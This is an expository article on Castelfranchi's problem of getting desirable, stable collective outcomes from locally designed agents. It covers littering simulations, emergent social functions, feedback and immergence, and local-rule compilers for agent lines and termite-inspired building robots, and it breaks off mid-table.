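# Engineering Social Order: Getting Desirable and Predictable Collective Outcomes from Local Design

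## What is the problem of social order among artificial agents?

The problem of social order among artificial agents is how to get a whole population of programs or robots to behave acceptably when nobody controls all of it. In this field, an agent is a program, robot or person that chooses its own actions based on what it perceives. A multi-agent system consists of several agents whose actions affect one another. The system is open if agents built by different parties can enter and leave it, as trading programs from rival firms can in an online market. Whoever runs such a market can write its software and perhaps one of the traders, but nobody directly writes the trading that results from the agents' interactions.

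The pedestrians on a busy shopping street are agents who come from anywhere and leave when they like. Someone with an empty cup finds the nearest bin full, sees that the next one is far away, and puts the cup on the ground. Others do the same, and by evening there is a heap around the bin. No pedestrian intended to make the heap, and none could have made it alone. A result is called emergent when it arises from the interactions among agents and is not part of any single agent's program or plan.

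Rangoni and Jager (2017), in *Social Dynamics of Littering and Adaptive Cleaning Strategies Explored Using Agent-Based Modelling*, reproduced the same heap in a simulation. Their simulated pedestrians weigh convenience against a norm of tidiness, and a bin attracts them less the further away it is. Each bin holds 100 pieces of litter, and pedestrians find out that a bin is full only when they reach it. The pedestrians follow no rule about making heaps. Yet on a scale from 0 (litter spread evenly) to 1 (all litter in one spot), the street scored about 0.7 with bins and about 0.2 without them.

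### Castelfranchi's question

In *Engineering Social Order* (2000), a paper for a workshop on engineering societies of agents, the Italian cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi gave the problem its best-known form. He asked how local design and agents that act on local interests and local views can produce collective results that are desirable, stable and reasonably predictable.

In local design, the designer programs one agent, or one kind of agent, and perhaps some features of the environment where the agents meet. The designer cannot set the collective outcome directly. In an open system, the designer also cannot control most of the agents, because other people wrote them.

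Local interests are the goals that each agent pursues for itself or for its owner. They need not be selfish. Castelfranchi (1998), in *Through the Minds of the Agents*, complained that economists and game theorists tacitly build selfishness into the word "rational", when rational choice is only a method for picking the best move given a set of motives, which may be benevolent. Engineers therefore can't rely on good intentions to solve the problem, because considerate agents can still produce a bad collective outcome.

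One reason is the third item, local views. Rangoni and Jager's simulated pedestrians judge how clean the street is only from the tiles around them. Real agents usually see more than that, but seldom everything that affects the result.

The outcome must also be stable, predictable and desirable. A stable pattern lasts while the agents go on acting and, in an open system, while some leave and others arrive, so a good result that occurs once by luck does not qualify. Predictability is a matter of degree, and Castelfranchi asked only for a reasonable amount of it. That might be the amount the computer scientist Jochen Fromm describes in *Ten Questions about Emergence*. He writes that probably nobody can work out the exact state of a complex system at each step, but one can hope to say roughly which kinds of pattern will appear, without saying when. The heap easily meets that standard, since anyone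 who has seen a park on a sunny day could have forecast it. It is also stable, because it lasts until somebody clears it away. But it is not desirable, so the question has to include desirability as a separate requirement.

Fromm traces an earlier, similar question to Pattie Maes, who asked in 1994 how to design a desired global structure from the interactions of many simple modules, and under what conditions such structures are stable. Fromm considered the question still open more than ten years later. Castelfranchi's version is harder because his agents, unlike simple modules, have beliefs and goals of their own and may have reasons to work against the design.

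In ordinary programming, a person writes the steps that the machine will carry out, and can correct a wrong result by finding the faulty line. Castelfranchi thought that agents undermine this in several ways. They adapt, so their behaviour next month may not be what the designer wrote. They also act without being told to, and they run on many machines with many owners, so no one sees the whole system. The computation that produces the collective result is the interaction among the agents, which no one writes.

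The computer scientist Nick Jennings, whom Fromm quotes, put it more strongly in the same year: "the patterns and the outcomes of the interactions are inherently unpredictable". Taken literally, that would mean an engineer could not design for any particular outcome. Castelfranchi makes the more modest and probably more useful point that designers can no longer directly instruct the system to produce a result, and have to find out how much they can still predict.

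In 1998, Castelfranchi rejected the natural proposal of making agents clever enough to foresee what they are collectively about to do. Even agents that plan, he wrote, cannot "understand, predict, and dominate all the global and compound effects of their actions". He did not prove this, but human experience supports it, since people plan all the time and still get traffic jams.

### Where the question comes from

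The idea that people produce an order none of them intends is much older than computing. Adam Smith wrote in 1776 that an individual who pursues his own interest often promotes that of society, as if an invisible hand were guiding him toward an end he did not intend. The philosopher and chemist Michael Polanyi later suggested the term "spontaneous order" for this, and the economist Friedrich Hayek popularized it, according to AdamSmithWorks' *Spontaneous Order in Adam Smith*. Norman Barry, in Econlib's *The Tradition of Spontaneous Order*, places such patterns in a "third realm" between the natural and the conventional, which consists of institutions and practices that result from human action but not from any specific human intention. Language and money are the usual examples.

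Castelfranchi has always preferred Smith's version to Hayek's, and in a later restatement, *For a science of layered mechanisms* (2014), he calls it the deeper and clearer of the two. Smith described the unintended result as an end that people in some sense pursue, which raises the question of how anyone can pursue what they do not intend. An answer would have to identify a mechanism, which the phrase "the invisible hand" does not do.

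Computer scientists, by contrast, came to the idea as a way of building things. Stephanie Forrest organised a conference on what she called emergent computation and wrote the introduction to its proceedings, *Emergent computation* (1990). Her definition has three parts, which Hiebeler (1990), in *Emergent Computation (Steph's defs)*, copied out for an online discussion group that October. In it, a collection of agents each follow explicit instructions, their interactions form global patterns that the instructions leave implicit, and those patterns have a natural interpretation as computations. The third part makes it engineering, since somebody has to be able to use the pattern for something. Forrest wrote that the concept "cannot contribute magical computational properties", but she hoped it would provide a way of thinking about design that might lead to more robust and efficient systems.

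Neither tradition quite supplies what Castelfranchi needed. Smith and Hayek were explaining orders that already existed, so they could be vague about which order would appear. An engineer has to ensure in advance that a particular order will appear. Forrest was concerned with design, but her agents follow instructions, while the agents that worried Castelfranchi have interests.

### Order for whom?

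"Order" here can mean either regularity, where behaviour forms a non-random pattern, or conformity, where behaviour agrees with a standard such as a law, a custom or an instruction. The two are easily confused, but either can occur without the other. If every driver in a town parks on the pavement, their behaviour is regular but breaks the rule against parking there. Visitors to a museum may all obey a sign against running and still take paths through the rooms that form no pattern.

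Castelfranchi defines social order as a stable and non-accidental pattern of interaction that serves the interests of some agent or group. The pattern does not have to be good for everyone, or even for most participants. In his 1998 article, he writes that social order is "neither necessarily cooperative nor a 'good' social function", and he counts systematic dysfunctions as forms of it. In a note to *Engineering Social Order*, he repeats this broad definition but limits the term in that paper to order that is desirable from the point of view of a designer, an observer or the participants.

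Entrenched littering is a good case to try this on, since most of the people involved dislike the result. Castelfranchi also uses leaving garbage around as an example of a behaviour that spreads. In a survey that Rangoni and Jager cite, most respondents expressed a strong personal obligation not to litter, yet 43% admitted to having littered in the past month. Rangoni and Jager also describe a field experiment in which Keizer, Lindenberg and Steg attached flyers to bicycles parked in an alley without bins. When the alley was clean, 53% of the cyclists kept the flyer, compared with 39% when it was full of litter. The effect is moderate, and close to half of the cyclists littered even in the clean alley. But it helps littering persist, because litter already on the ground weakens people's motive not to add more.

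Rangoni and Jager tuned their simulation to these figures and let litter build up on a wider street with 100 pedestrians. It accumulated slowly at first, then much faster near the level that the average pedestrian would tolerate. Four cleaners wandering at random were enough to keep a clean street clean, but cleaning up a dirty one took at least five. So with four cleaners, the same people following the same rules could apparently sustain either a clean street or a dirty one, depending on how clean it was at the start. The exact numbers are tentative, because the researchers tried 10,000 random combinations of settings and several matched the field data nearly as well as the one they used.

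The dirty street is an order in the sense of regularity, because it is stable, it is no accident, and the pedestrians' own actions keep it going, but it is not an order in the sense of conformity to the norm against littering. Under Castelfranchi's definition, the answer depends on whose interests count. Each person who drops a cup saves a walk to the bin. If that small convenience is enough, the clause about interests excludes very little, since somebody nearly always benefits from a stable pattern. If it is not enough, the definition would need to specify how large the benefit must be and who must receive it, which it does not.

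Restricting the problem to desirable order helps only partly, because designers, observers and participants can disagree about what is desirable. An engineer who promises a desirable outcome therefore has to say who desires it. For example, a visitor sees the heap of litter around the bin as a mess. Rangoni and Jager point out that for whoever has to keep the whole street clean, the heap is better than the same litter scattered about, because it is easier to pick up and fewer people see it, so fewer are tempted to add to it.

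Castelfranchi later drew a political conclusion. In a 2014 article, he argued that spontaneous order is less disinterested than it looks and systematically favours powerful agents. He was objecting to an assumption he found in Hayek, or at least in the popular version of Hayek, that understanding and deliberate planning could never do better than what arises unplanned. He gives no measurements to support the claim about power. His closest thing to an illustration is that consumers would play their role rather badly if they realised how marketing creates the needs it then satisfies. Hayek's defenders would reply that planners lack the scattered knowledge that a market draws on, and Castelfranchi doesn't really answer that objection in the article. But an engineer can rely on the weaker claim that a pattern can last without being good for the people who keep it going, which the littered street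 is enough to support.

### Five approaches and no solution

Castelfranchi distinguished five ways of going after social order in artificial systems. The street can illustrate each of them.

- Coordination infrastructure: the designer shapes the medium through which the agents interact, so that it steers them or makes some actions impossible, as a barrier does where a norm would only forbid (a kiosk that sells drinks only in cups it takes back).
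- Social control: agents act to make one another conform to norms, with anything from a disapproving look to a fine.
- Organisation: the designer lays down roles and the duties that go with them, such as a fixed stretch of pavement for each cleaner.
- Shared minds: the agents hold a common goal and a common plan, like residents who agree to sweep the street together on Sunday.
- Spontaneous order: the designer relies on a pattern that the agents' own actions produce and maintain, whether or not any of them has it in mind.

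He regarded these as complementary and thought designers should exploit all of them. He complained that computer scientists had relied too heavily on rigid rules, constraining infrastructure and security devices. He favoured social control, above all the decentralised kind, in which ordinary agents keep each other in line without a central authority.

Castelfranchi's other work gives some of the reasons for not relying on a single approach. Shared minds require agents that really do want the same thing. The 1998 article separates strict cooperation, where two agents have a common goal and neither can reach it alone, from exchange, where each helps the other only for what it gets in return. An agent that cheats under strict cooperation harms itself, but in an exchange a rational agent should try to take the benefit and give nothing back. Programs that belong to competing firms will mostly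 be in exchange relationships, so a designer who treats them as a team will be disappointed. As Castelfranchi put it in 2014, "Society is not 'team work'". Spontaneous order requires very little of the agents, but it may well settle on a bad outcome, such as the dirty street.

His general conclusion was that designers can mostly shape a society only indirectly, by setting the conditions in which agents act. The alley experiment shows how hard it can be to predict the results. Keizer and his colleagues also tried putting up a sign against littering. Rangoni and Jager report that in the clean alley, the share of cyclists who kept the flyer rose from 53% to 61% with the sign. In the littered alley, it fell from 39% to 30% with the same kind of sign. The proposed explanation is that a sign draws attention to the norm and, where there is litter, to the fact that people are ignoring it. If so,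 a sign's effect depends on the state of the alley as well as on its wording.

Indirect design can also work. In the simulation, Rangoni and Jager tried a regime that sent out more cleaners when the street was dirtier. With litter initially on 70% of the street and each cleaner working independently, the regime used 19 cleaners at first, but after about 750 steps four were enough. Pedestrians littered less because the street was cleaner, although nobody had instructed them to be tidier.

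That success was on a simulated street with one norm and one kind of agent, and the researchers could rerun the simulation if they disliked the result. Castelfranchi admitted that his paper offered no solution to the general problem. Thirteen years later, in *Modeling the Social Intelligence We Need*, an invited talk at an international AI conference, Castelfranchi (2013) still asked whether the people who make up a society fully understand and intend it.

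## How do unintended results keep themselves going?

Some unintended results last because they strengthen the beliefs or goals that led people to cause them. Castelfranchi calls such a result a social function, even if nobody has noticed it. A function in this sense can be harmful, although the word usually suggests something useful.

An action's function can be far from the agent's motive for doing it. *For a science of layered mechanisms* points out that people eat out of hunger, for pleasure or from habit, and that very few eat to get proteins and vitamins, which science discovered only recently. Natural selection explains how motive and function stay connected in eating, since animals that never felt hungry would have left few descendants. The connection has no equally obvious explanation in queueing or littering.

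### From accident to function

*Emergent Functionality Among Intelligent Systems* (Castelfranchi and Conte, 1992) illustrates the problem with a story about two vandals who have never met. Both go to an art gallery to destroy the same picture. A guard stops one of them, and while he is busy with her, the other tears the canvas. Each did something that served the other's goal, but only by luck. If they had planned this together, their cooperation would have been intentional.

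Now suppose a third person owns other pictures by the same painter and expects them to rise in value if this one is destroyed. She recruits both vandals and tells neither about the other. A cooperative plan now exists, but only in her mind. Castelfranchi and his colleague Rosaria Conte thought this arrangement was typical of many organisations. An engineer who designs a society of agents is in roughly the same position as she is.

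Castelfranchi and Conte's final step is to remove the third person as well. The agents' actions still keep fitting together, because their joint result makes those actions more likely to recur. Their example is a market in which producers want to sell, and consumers want useful goods and avoid bad ones. The quality of goods improves, although none of them is trying to improve it.

Castelfranchi and Conte's definition of a function applies to anything that occurs repeatedly, where each occurrence helps to produce the next, such as generations of an insect. A behaviour is functional if one of its unintended effects acts back on whatever produces the repetitions and makes more of them likely. The definition allows "a mechanism of reproduction whatsoever", so it covers both insects and customs. The hard part is identifying the mechanism in a society, which the definition doesn't do.

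Six years later, Castelfranchi proposed a mechanism for agents that have beliefs and goals. It has five steps:

1. An agent acts intentionally, on the basis of its beliefs and goals.
2. The action has an effect that the agent does not know about, or at least does not intend.
3. That effect strengthens the beliefs or goals that led to the action.
4. In similar circumstances, the agent is now more likely to do the same thing, which produces the effect again.
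5. The effect is no longer an accident, because the behaviour now exists partly thanks to it. It is still unintended.

Castelfranchi mentions the division of labour and leaving garbage around as examples, but he does not take either of them through the steps.

To see how a division of labour can sustain itself, imagine an office with an unreliable printer. Ana sits nearest to it, so she clears the first paper jam, which takes her 20 minutes. When it jams again, a colleague remembers this and asks her for help, wanting only to get a page printed. Ana gets some practice and the colleague gets none, though neither of them intended this. By the tenth jam, Ana needs five minutes, while anyone else would still need 20. The belief that Ana is the person to ask was hardly justified at first, but her practice has made it true. So people ask her even more readily, and within a few months the office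 has a printer specialist whom nobody appointed. The office saves 15 minutes per jam, but Ana may be worse off because she keeps getting interrupted. This is consistent with the model, in which a function can go against the interests of some of the agents who sustain it.

Someone who drops an empty cup on the street wants to get rid of it and thinks that one more won't matter there. The cup stays after she leaves, and the next person takes it as further evidence that people litter on this street. She may never come back, so the effect has to work on newcomers, whereas in the office the same colleagues keep returning to the printer and their own belief grows stronger. The model therefore needs to cover the spread of a behaviour from one agent to another as well as its repetition by one agent, as Castelfranchi intended.

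The effect of litter also depends on which belief it changes. In *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990) distinguished norms about what most people do from norms about what most people approve of, and noted that the two can conflict. A littered street is evidence of what people do. Someone can conclude that everybody litters there and still disapprove of littering, which may be why so many people who feel obliged not to litter do it anyway.

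The third step can also have the opposite effect. Rangoni and Jager report that a single piece of litter in a clean place reduces littering, perhaps because it draws attention to how clean everything else is. If so, the loop only starts to sustain littering once there is more litter on the ground.

### Elster's objection

In 1982, the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster criticized the habit of explaining social practices by their benefits. Even if employers benefit from punctual workers, for example, that does not explain why schools teach punctuality. The benefit comes after the teaching, so the explanation also needs a feedback mechanism through which the benefit keeps the teaching going. Biologists can usually point to natural selection, but social scientists have no comparably general mechanism.

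Castelfranchi, citing Elster, turned this into a problem about agents that think by asking how good results can reinforce their actions "without becoming simple intentions". Agents that notice the benefit and act to get it are simply pursuing a goal, so there is no need to talk about functions. But if they don't notice it, it is hard to see how it could influence their decisions.

One answer, which Castelfranchi associates with the Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs, is that unintended effects shape habits and automatic reactions but not deliberate choices. Castelfranchi thought this too easy, because it implies that people stop serving social functions as soon as they start to think. He seems to be right, since a colleague who thinks carefully about whom to ask about the printer will still ask Ana, perhaps with more confidence than one who asks her out of habit.

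His own answer is that agents need to notice only a small part of what is going on. Ana's colleagues notice that she is quick, but they don't have to notice that the office has developed a division of labour. In the 2014 article, he writes that functions maintain themselves "through agents' mental representations but not as mental representations".

This is a good reply to Elster when someone can name the belief that changes and show what changes it. The five steps do not supply these details, which have to be worked out for each case and are easy to leave incomplete. In the market example, a shopper goes back to a baker because last week's loaf was good. She would go back even if all the other bakers were getting worse, so the general quality of bread in town does not affect her choice. Better bread overall may therefore be just a by-product of many separate decisions, with no feedback of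 its own. To show that it is a function, Castelfranchi and Conte would need evidence that the general quality acts back on buyers or sellers, perhaps by making shoppers fussier. They assert that the effect selects the behaviour, but they do not show how.

The most direct test would be to remove the collective effect while leaving each agent's private reason for acting unchanged. For example, a town could clear a street of litter every night without moving any of the bins. Dropping a cup would still save the same walk to a bin, so if people littered less, the litter itself must have been helping to sustain the habit. Keizer's alley experiment comes close, because a flyer on a bicycle is as much a nuisance in a clean alley as in a dirty one. Littering was 14 percentage points more common in the dirty alley, so the existing litter accounts for somewhat less than a quarter of the littering there.

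That experiment tests only one pass through the loop, from litter to more littering. A fuller test would follow a street for weeks and ask passers-by what they believe other people do there. In *Making Visible "The Invisible Hand"*, Castelfranchi writes that no approach is better than simulation for understanding the causal mechanisms that link individual minds to social structures. A simulation can show that a loop of a given strength would be enough to sustain a pattern, but not that the loop exists on real streets, because the programmer built it into the model.

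### Learning or foresight?

Castelfranchi set out his five steps in a reply to the sociologist Michael Macy, whose *Social Order in Artificial Worlds* (1998) had criticised the usual game-theoretic explanation of cooperation. That explanation starts from the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. If they expect to meet again, cooperation can become worthwhile, because each can respond later to what the other does now. The political scientist Robert Axelrod called this effect of expected future meetings "the shadow of the future".

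Macy did not deny that this can happen, but he thought it explained little of everyday life. People stand in line, take turns and tell the truth without calculating what they will get for it. He attributed such habits to "the lessons of the past", which act in two ways. Through reinforcement, the consequences of an action change how likely a person is to repeat it. Through reproduction, some rules of behaviour become more common in a population and others die out. A rule can spread this way even if it harms the people who follow it, for instance if it leads them to help others who follow it.

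Castelfranchi agreed that consequences change the probability that an action will be repeated, whether or not anyone foresaw them, but he objected to leaving out beliefs, goals and expectations. In his view, what agents learn from the past changes what they expect and want, and they then act with the future in mind.

In his *Reply* (1998), Macy accepted much of this and remarked that even pigeons anticipate the food pellet when they press the lever. But he added that if unintended consequences select a behaviour, it may not matter what the agent intended. The purposes people give for their actions may be little more than explanations they make up afterwards.

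The two were closer than they sound. Castelfranchi conceded in a note that one could treat a set of beliefs and goals as a complicated rule, with the beliefs as its conditions and the goals as its actions. The remaining difference is partly about how much detail a model needs.

Colleagues may ask Ana for help because they believe she is quickest or out of reinforced habit, and most offices probably contain some of each. The difference matters when circumstances change. Suppose an email announces that a new printer, of a kind Ana has never used, will arrive tomorrow. Colleagues who ask her because they believe she is quickest can stop at once, but those who ask out of habit will keep going to her desk until enough wasted trips weaken the habit.

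A designer would therefore have to influence these colleagues in different ways. According to the 2014 article, changing the behaviour of agents that act on beliefs and goals requires changing their goals, which in turn requires changing their beliefs. Information can change beliefs quickly, and equally quickly when it is false. To change a habit, the designer has to change what happens when people act on it, then wait for the habit to change.

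### What agents can see of the whole

According to the 2014 article, a collective result can influence the agents who produce it, either through learning or because they understand and intend it. Its effect depends partly on how much of it they can see. Agents who see the whole result may care about it, as when residents notice their street getting dirty and start picking up litter, or they may use that knowledge for their own ends. Other agents may receive only a partial signal, such as a price. A baker can respond to a rise in the price of flour by buying less, without knowing whether a harvest failed or a rival bakery opened.

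Agents who see more of the whole don't always produce better results, because the results depend on how they respond to what they see. Suppose that 1,000 drivers commute every morning on two equal roads, A and B. Each road takes 10 minutes when empty, plus one minute for every 50 cars on it. With 500 cars on each road, everyone's trip takes 20 minutes.

One Monday, 600 drivers take road A and 400 take road B, so the trip takes 22 minutes on A and 18 on B. That evening, all 1,000 see the same congestion report and decide to take the faster road. On Tuesday, A is empty and everyone spends 30 minutes on B. Tuesday's report shows A as the faster road, so on Wednesday everyone spends 30 minutes there instead. As long as they all follow the report, they will keep switching roads together, and each trip will take 10 minutes longer than it needs to. Each report is accurate about the day that has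 just ended, but it is a bad guide to the next day because all the drivers respond to it in the same way.

Now suppose only 5% of the drivers on the slower road switch each evening. Thirty leave A after Monday, leaving 570 cars on Tuesday, about 542 on Wednesday and about 514 on Thursday. After that, each road's traffic alternates between roughly 513 and 487 cars, and travel times differ by only about half a minute. If drivers also ignore differences of less than a minute, the traffic settles on Thursday.

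The size of the swing depends on the share of drivers who switch. Call this share r, and suppose that the slower road has 500 + d cars. Then r(500 + d) drivers leave it each evening. The same swing repeats from day to day when that number equals 2d, because the other road then has 500 + d cars. Solving for d gives

d = 500r / (2 − r).

d is about 13 if 5% switch, about 167 if half switch, and 500 if all switch. A designer can therefore calm the traffic without making the report more accurate, for instance by sending it to a few drivers at a time.

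If all 600 drivers on A moved to B out of concern for the others, they would cause the same jam as selfish drivers. Only 100 of them should move, and they need some way of deciding which 100. One solution is for each driver to switch with a probability of one in six. About 100 would then move, typically give or take nine.

A driver who knows only their own travel time, say 22 minutes on A, does not know that B took 18 and may try B only now and then. Such drivers would probably adjust slowly, but no shared report would send them all to the same road on the same day.

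The jam on B is unintended and feeds back on the drivers' beliefs, but it weakens their belief that B is the faster road. A function would strengthen the belief behind the action, so the jam is not a function of their choosing B. An even split sustains itself because equal travel times give nobody a reason to switch, so it is an equilibrium, a state in which no agent gains by changing its own behaviour alone. In the 2014 article, Castelfranchi says that social order must be an equilibrium and must also reproduce itself through a causal loop. The even split seems to satisfy both conditions, and he does not explain how to recognise an equilibrium that does not reproduce itself in this way.

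### Immergence

Emergence runs from individuals to the collective pattern. Researchers call the reverse, in which the pattern shapes individual minds, immergence. *Emergence in Agent based Computational Social Science* (Dessalles, Ferber and Phan, 2008) credits the word to the sociologist Nigel Gilbert and describes two ways a pattern can act on agents. The pattern can change what agents believe, if they perceive it, or change the circumstances in which they act. Both happen in the office. Some people have noticed that Ana is the printer specialist and ask her for that reason. A new employee who hasn't noticed this will probably end up at her desk too, because nobody else can fix the printer any more.

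In *Emergence In the Loop*, Andrighetto, Conte and Turrini define immergence more narrowly. It happens when a pattern gives rise to something new in agents' minds, which then leads them to conform to the pattern. Their main example is norms. People at a bus stop may form a line because it is convenient. Once they think people ought to queue there, they have a reason to stay in line even when pushing ahead would be easy, and to object when somebody else pushes ahead.

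An observer who only counted people in line could not tell these two situations apart. Andrighetto and colleagues criticize theories that treat norms as mere regularities for the same limitation. Such theories can explain why fair behaviour is useful, but not whether each agent discovered its advantages separately or gave in to pressure from others. Their paper presented the plan for a three-year European project that would build a simulator to study this and apply it to open-source software communities.

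The distinction also separates norms from most social functions. Castelfranchi suggests in the 2014 article that some collective phenomena, including norms, must be represented in agents' minds to reproduce themselves, while social functions can remain unnoticed. He considered both kinds of feedback essential and, according to *Agent Cognitive Capabilities and Orders of Social Emergence*, held that social simulation is not really social until it can account for feedback.

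Agents that recognise a pattern may also react against it. After a week of 30-minute trips, some commuters might realise that the report always suggests the wrong road, and start taking the other one. If exactly half did so, each road would have 500 cars the next morning, and with equal travel times nobody would have a reason to switch. If all did so, they would crowd onto the road that the report had just called slow, and stay there until they changed their minds again. In both cases the pattern has changed the drivers' minds, so this is immergence in the broad sense. But the drivers are no longer acting in conformity with the pattern, so it doesn't meet the narrower definition.

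## When can local rules be derived from a wanted outcome?

The most complete answer to Castelfranchi's question would be a procedure that takes a description of the wanted outcome and returns a program for the agents and a proof that it always produces that outcome. Researchers have found such procedures for some kinds of pattern and building. These procedures all rely on agents that do exactly what the designer programmed.

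A cellular automaton is a row or grid of simple programs, called cells, each of which repeatedly updates its state according to the states of its neighbours. John Conway's Game of Life is the best-known example. People who study these systems usually choose a rule and ask what patterns it will produce. An engineer has the inverse problem of finding a rule that produces a wanted pattern.

Testing every rule is impractical even in small cases. Suppose each cell is 0 or 1, and its next state depends on its own state and those of the two neighbours on each side. These five cells have 32 possible combinations of states. A rule sets the next state for each combination, so there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible rules. An engineer would have to run each rule from every possible starting arrangement to test it.

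### Agents in a line

In *Automated Global-to-Local Programming in 1-D Spatial Multi-Agent Systems*, Yamins and Nagpal (2008) solved the inverse problem of deriving local rules from a wanted outcome for agents arranged in a line. One of their examples from nature was the fruit fly embryo, whose cells have identical genetic programs but form a regular series of stripes within hours of fertilization.

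Each agent in the model has a state, which can be as simple as 0 or 1. It sees the states of the agents within a certain number of places, called the radius, on each side. It can tell left from right and notices if the line ends within its radius, but it doesn't know the line's length or its own position. A local rule is a table that gives the agent's next state for everything it might see. All the agents use the same table. They may act one at a time, in groups or all together, and in any order, as long as every agent keeps getting turns.

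A pattern is a set of acceptable arrangements. The pattern 1000, for example, consists of 1000, 10001000, 100010001000 and so on. A rule is a robust solution if it brings the line to an acceptable arrangement and keeps it there, whatever the starting arrangement and the order of turns. The definition covers only lengths at which the pattern exists, since no rule could fit the pattern 1000 to a line of seven agents. A robust solution also repairs damage, because a scrambled line is another starting arrangement.

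In *Tutorial Notes*, Yamins (2007) gives a simple robust solution with radius 1 for the pattern 10. The agent at the left end takes state 1, and every other agent takes the opposite of the state on its left. After its first turn, the left-end agent stays in state 1. The second agent then takes state 0 at its next turn and keeps it, and so on down the line.

### Which patterns can agents check?

Many patterns have no robust solution at all. The agents have to stop changing when the whole line is right, and must not all stop while it is wrong, although each of them sees only its own neighbourhood. Yamins and Nagpal's proof that this limits what agents can build takes four steps:

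1. Suppose that some rule is a robust solution. On a line of suitable length, it eventually produces an acceptable arrangement that no longer changes.
2. In that arrangement every agent keeps its state. So for each neighbourhood that occurs there, the table must tell the agent to stay as it is.
3. Now list every neighbourhood for which the table tells the agent to stay as it is. If all the agents in some arrangement have neighbourhoods on this list, none of them will ever change.
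4. Such an arrangement must be acceptable, because a robust solution cannot get stuck in a wrong one.

The agents can therefore check the line by comparing their own neighbourhoods with the list. If every agent finds a match, the whole line is right. Yamins and Nagpal call this list a local check scheme. A pattern is locally checkable if it has such a scheme for some radius, and only locally checkable patterns can have a robust solution.

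The pattern 1000 is locally checkable, but not with a radius of 1. On a line of eight agents, the only correct arrangement is 10001000. The middle agent in each group of three 0s has a 0 on either side, and the rule must leave it unchanged. In the wrong arrangement 10000000, every agent except the first two and the last is also a 0 with a 0 on either side. Those three see what the agents in the same places see in the correct arrangement. So any radius-1 rule that leaves 10001000 unchanged also leaves 10000000 unchanged.

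With a radius of 2, eight neighbourhoods are enough. Agents in the interior of the line accept 10001, 00010, 00100 and 01000, where the middle digit is their own state. At the left end, the first agent accepts 100 and the second accepts 1000. At the right end, the second-to-last agent accepts 1000 and the last accepts 000. The agents can now detect a fourth 0 in a row, because the third agent in 10000000 sees 10000, which is not on the list.

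A pattern with 1s in the left half of the line and 0s in the right half is much harder. With 12 agents, the correct arrangement is 111111000000, while 111111100000 is wrong because it has seven 1s and five 0s. If the radius is 2, every agent in the wrong arrangement sees the same thing as some agent in the correct one. The boundary and both ends look the same, and the rest is a uniform stretch of 1s or 0s, so any rule that leaves the correct arrangement unchanged also leaves the wrong one unchanged.

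With a larger radius, the same problem occurs on longer lines. For any radius r, the boundary in a line of 4r + 4 agents can shift by one place without any agent being able to tell, so no single rule works for every length. A fixed amount of extra memory doesn't help either, because the agents would have to compare two numbers that can be as large as the length of the line. An agent could work out its state immediately if it knew the line's length and its own position, but neither is local information.

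The commuters choosing between two equal roads had a similar difficulty. A driver whose trip on road A takes 20 minutes can infer that 500 cars are on it, but can't tell that this is half without knowing that there are 1,000 drivers.

### A wave of correctness

Yamins and Nagpal also proved the converse, that every locally checkable pattern has a robust solution, and they showed how to construct it.

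The construction is easiest for patterns such as 1000, where the states so far determine the next one. Each agent looks at the agents to its left. If they fit the pattern, it takes the state that comes next. Otherwise, it waits. The correct stretch at the left end therefore grows to the right, one agent at a time.

Other patterns leave a choice. Suppose ten agents have to form some number of 100s followed by some number of 1000s. After the first 100, the next state could be 0, which completes a 1000, or 1, which starts another block. The agents try 0 first and continue with 1000s, which gives 1000100010, where the last block doesn't fit. The agent at the right end then takes a special state as a signal, and the agents pass the signal left until it reaches one that can switch to the other choice. Here that is the fourth agent, which changes from 0 to 1. The next attempt gives 1001000100, which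 doesn't fit either, and the one after that gives 1001001000, which does. No agent keeps a record of the attempts, because the states in the line determine what to try next.

If the check scheme has radius r, the resulting rule needs a radius of at most 2r + 2 and a few extra states for the signals. The number of attempts can grow exponentially with the length of the line, but Yamins also found a version whose running time grows only in proportion to it.

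A designer whose agents cannot see far can give them more memory instead. The pattern 1000 requires a radius of 2 with two states, but agents with four states can form 1234 instead, which needs a radius of only 1 because each state shows the agent's place in the block. Similarly, agents that see farther can manage with less memory. Agents that count off positions from 1 to 8 need eight states if each looks only at its left neighbour. With two states, they can repeat the sequence 10111000 instead. Every possible group of three digits starts exactly once in each repetition, so any three neighbouring digits identify a position.

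Yamins and Nagpal combined these steps into what they call a global-to-local compiler. The user supplies a few sample lines and a radius, and the compiler accepts every neighbourhood of that size that occurs in the samples. With a radius of 3, the samples 100100, 10001000 and 1001000 specify the pattern of 100s followed by 1000s. But the user has to choose the radius carefully. Given a line that repeats 1000000 three times, a radius of 4 produces the intended pattern, while a radius of 2 also accepts lines with unevenly spaced 1s.

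The proof that a target must be locally checkable also applies to agents in other layouts, but the construction is harder to extend. In *Self-stabilisation of Cellular Automata on Tilings*, Fatès (2021) looked for cellular automata that repair a finite number of errors in an otherwise valid tiling. Fatès found automata that do this in linear or quadratic time for several families of local constraints, but the problem is inherently hard for some others.

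### The TERMES robots

Physical robots also have to cope with gravity and each other's bodies. *Designing Collective Behavior in a Termite-Inspired Robot Construction Team* (Werfel, Petersen and Nagpal, 2014) presented TERMES, a system in which small climbing robots build towers and walls from foam bricks without a supervisor. The user specifies the finished structure, a compiler derives traffic rules from it, and every robot gets a copy of the rules before work starts.

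Each robot carries one brick at a time and senses only its immediate surroundings. It can climb up or down a step of one brick but not two, and it cannot force a brick into a gap between two others. The robots never remove bricks, so a misplaced brick could permanently ruin a building.

The compiler treats the structure as a grid of sites seen from above, each with a final height. Between every two neighbouring sites it draws an arrow for the direction robots must travel. Every site must lie on a route from the first brick, called the seed, to an exit, rising or falling by at most one brick at each step. The arrows must lead outward along each row, so that no robot has to close a gap, and they must not form a loop. The compiler tries one set of arrows after another and backtracks when it gets stuck. In the worst case, the search time grows exponentially with the number of sites, though typical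 structures seem to go much faster. If no valid set of arrows exists for the chosen seed, the compiler reports this before any robot moves.

The robots then all repeat the same routine. A robot fetches a brick, circles the structure until it finds the seed, climbs up and follows the arrows. It may add its brick at a site that is below its final height if two conditions hold:

- Every site with an arrow pointing to this one is either higher than it or already finished.
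- Every site that this one points to is level with it, unless the finished structure will have a step there that is too high to climb anyway.

The robot then moves one site further and puts the brick down on the site it has just left.

For example, a row of four sites might have final heights of 1, 2, 2 and 1, with the seed already filling the first site. Five robots arrive one after another, and each adds its brick at the first site where the rules allow it.

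| Robot | Adds a brick at | Heights afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | site 2 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
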